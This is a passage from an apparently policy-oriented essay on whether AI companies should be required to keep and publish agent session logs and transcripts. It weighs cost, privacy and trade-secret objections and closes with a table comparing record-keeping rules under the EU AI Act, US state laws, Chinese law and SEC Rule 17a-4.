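Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and make companies publish agent traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Victims and researchers could then study the agents' side of an attack without negotiating for the transcripts.

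Engineers are also proposing common formats for logs. Shaw cites *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and nobody has to follow it. A shared format would make it easier to combine logs from several companies, but it would not require any company to keep logs.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a system that deals more directly with missing records. It would collect and sign the logs of every agent session that contributed to a piece of software, and block the software's release if the evidence is missing or can't be verified. They describe the design but report no results from using it. Its advantage is that a missing record would hold up the developer's release immediately, instead of mattering only after an incident or inspection.

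### Objections and replies

The EU postponed its rules partly because companies found compliance more burdensome than expected. Storing text is cheap, as the earlier calculation showed, so the expense lies mostly in building the logging, making the records searchable and reviewing them. A small company may find that hard, and the Act allows smaller firms simpler documentation. Publishing transcripts would cost much more than storing them because someone has to check each one for secrets, and METR's inquiry at OpenAI showed that reading transcripts is expensive. Cost is therefore a reasonable objection to publishing everything, but a weak one to keeping text logs for six months or a year.

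Requiring companies to keep logs for longer puts more people's privacy at risk from leaks and court orders. The EU Act lets data protection law override its six-month minimum, which protects users but leaves companies unsure how long they may keep a conversation. A clearer rule would set separate periods for different kinds of record. Publishing transcripts of an attack may also reveal the victim's credentials, or instructions that other attackers could copy. Redaction only partly reduces these risks, as the dispute over OpenAI's sample of chats showed.

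Companies can object that transcripts reveal trade secrets, including how they test their models and how the models reason, which competitors could use to train their own. OpenAI and Anthropic already withhold the raw reasoning from paying customers. Giving regulators confidential access, as in Articles 21 and 78, answers most of this objection, but outsiders then have to trust the regulator, and many European countries have barely set one up. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, which shows that a company can choose to release the record of a serious incident.

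The case for compulsory publication is strongest for serious incidents, after a delay for repairs and with the victim's secrets removed. Requiring companies to publish all agent traces would probably backfire, because a company that must publish whatever it records, and isn't punished for recording too little, is safest recording little. Any duty to disclose records therefore needs to come with a duty to create them and a penalty for unexplained gaps. Financial firms already face both, but most AI companies do not.

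| Rule | Who must keep records | What they must keep | How long | Is completeness required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months, subject to other law | Not expressly, except that biometric identification logs must cover each use |
| EU AI Act, Article 18, same dates | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical and quality documents | Ten years | For the listed documents, but not for logs |
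| California employment rules | Employers | Data from automated decisions and other personnel records | Four years, or longer after a complaint | For records that exist, with no duty to create them |
| California frontier law | Frontier developers | Unredacted information behind published safety documents | Five years | No duty to keep full logs |
| New York frontier law, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Mainly a duty to report incidents | No general period for agent logs | No |
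| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network logs | At least six months | Not expressly |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers | Business communications | Three years | Yes, with automatic checks of the storage process |
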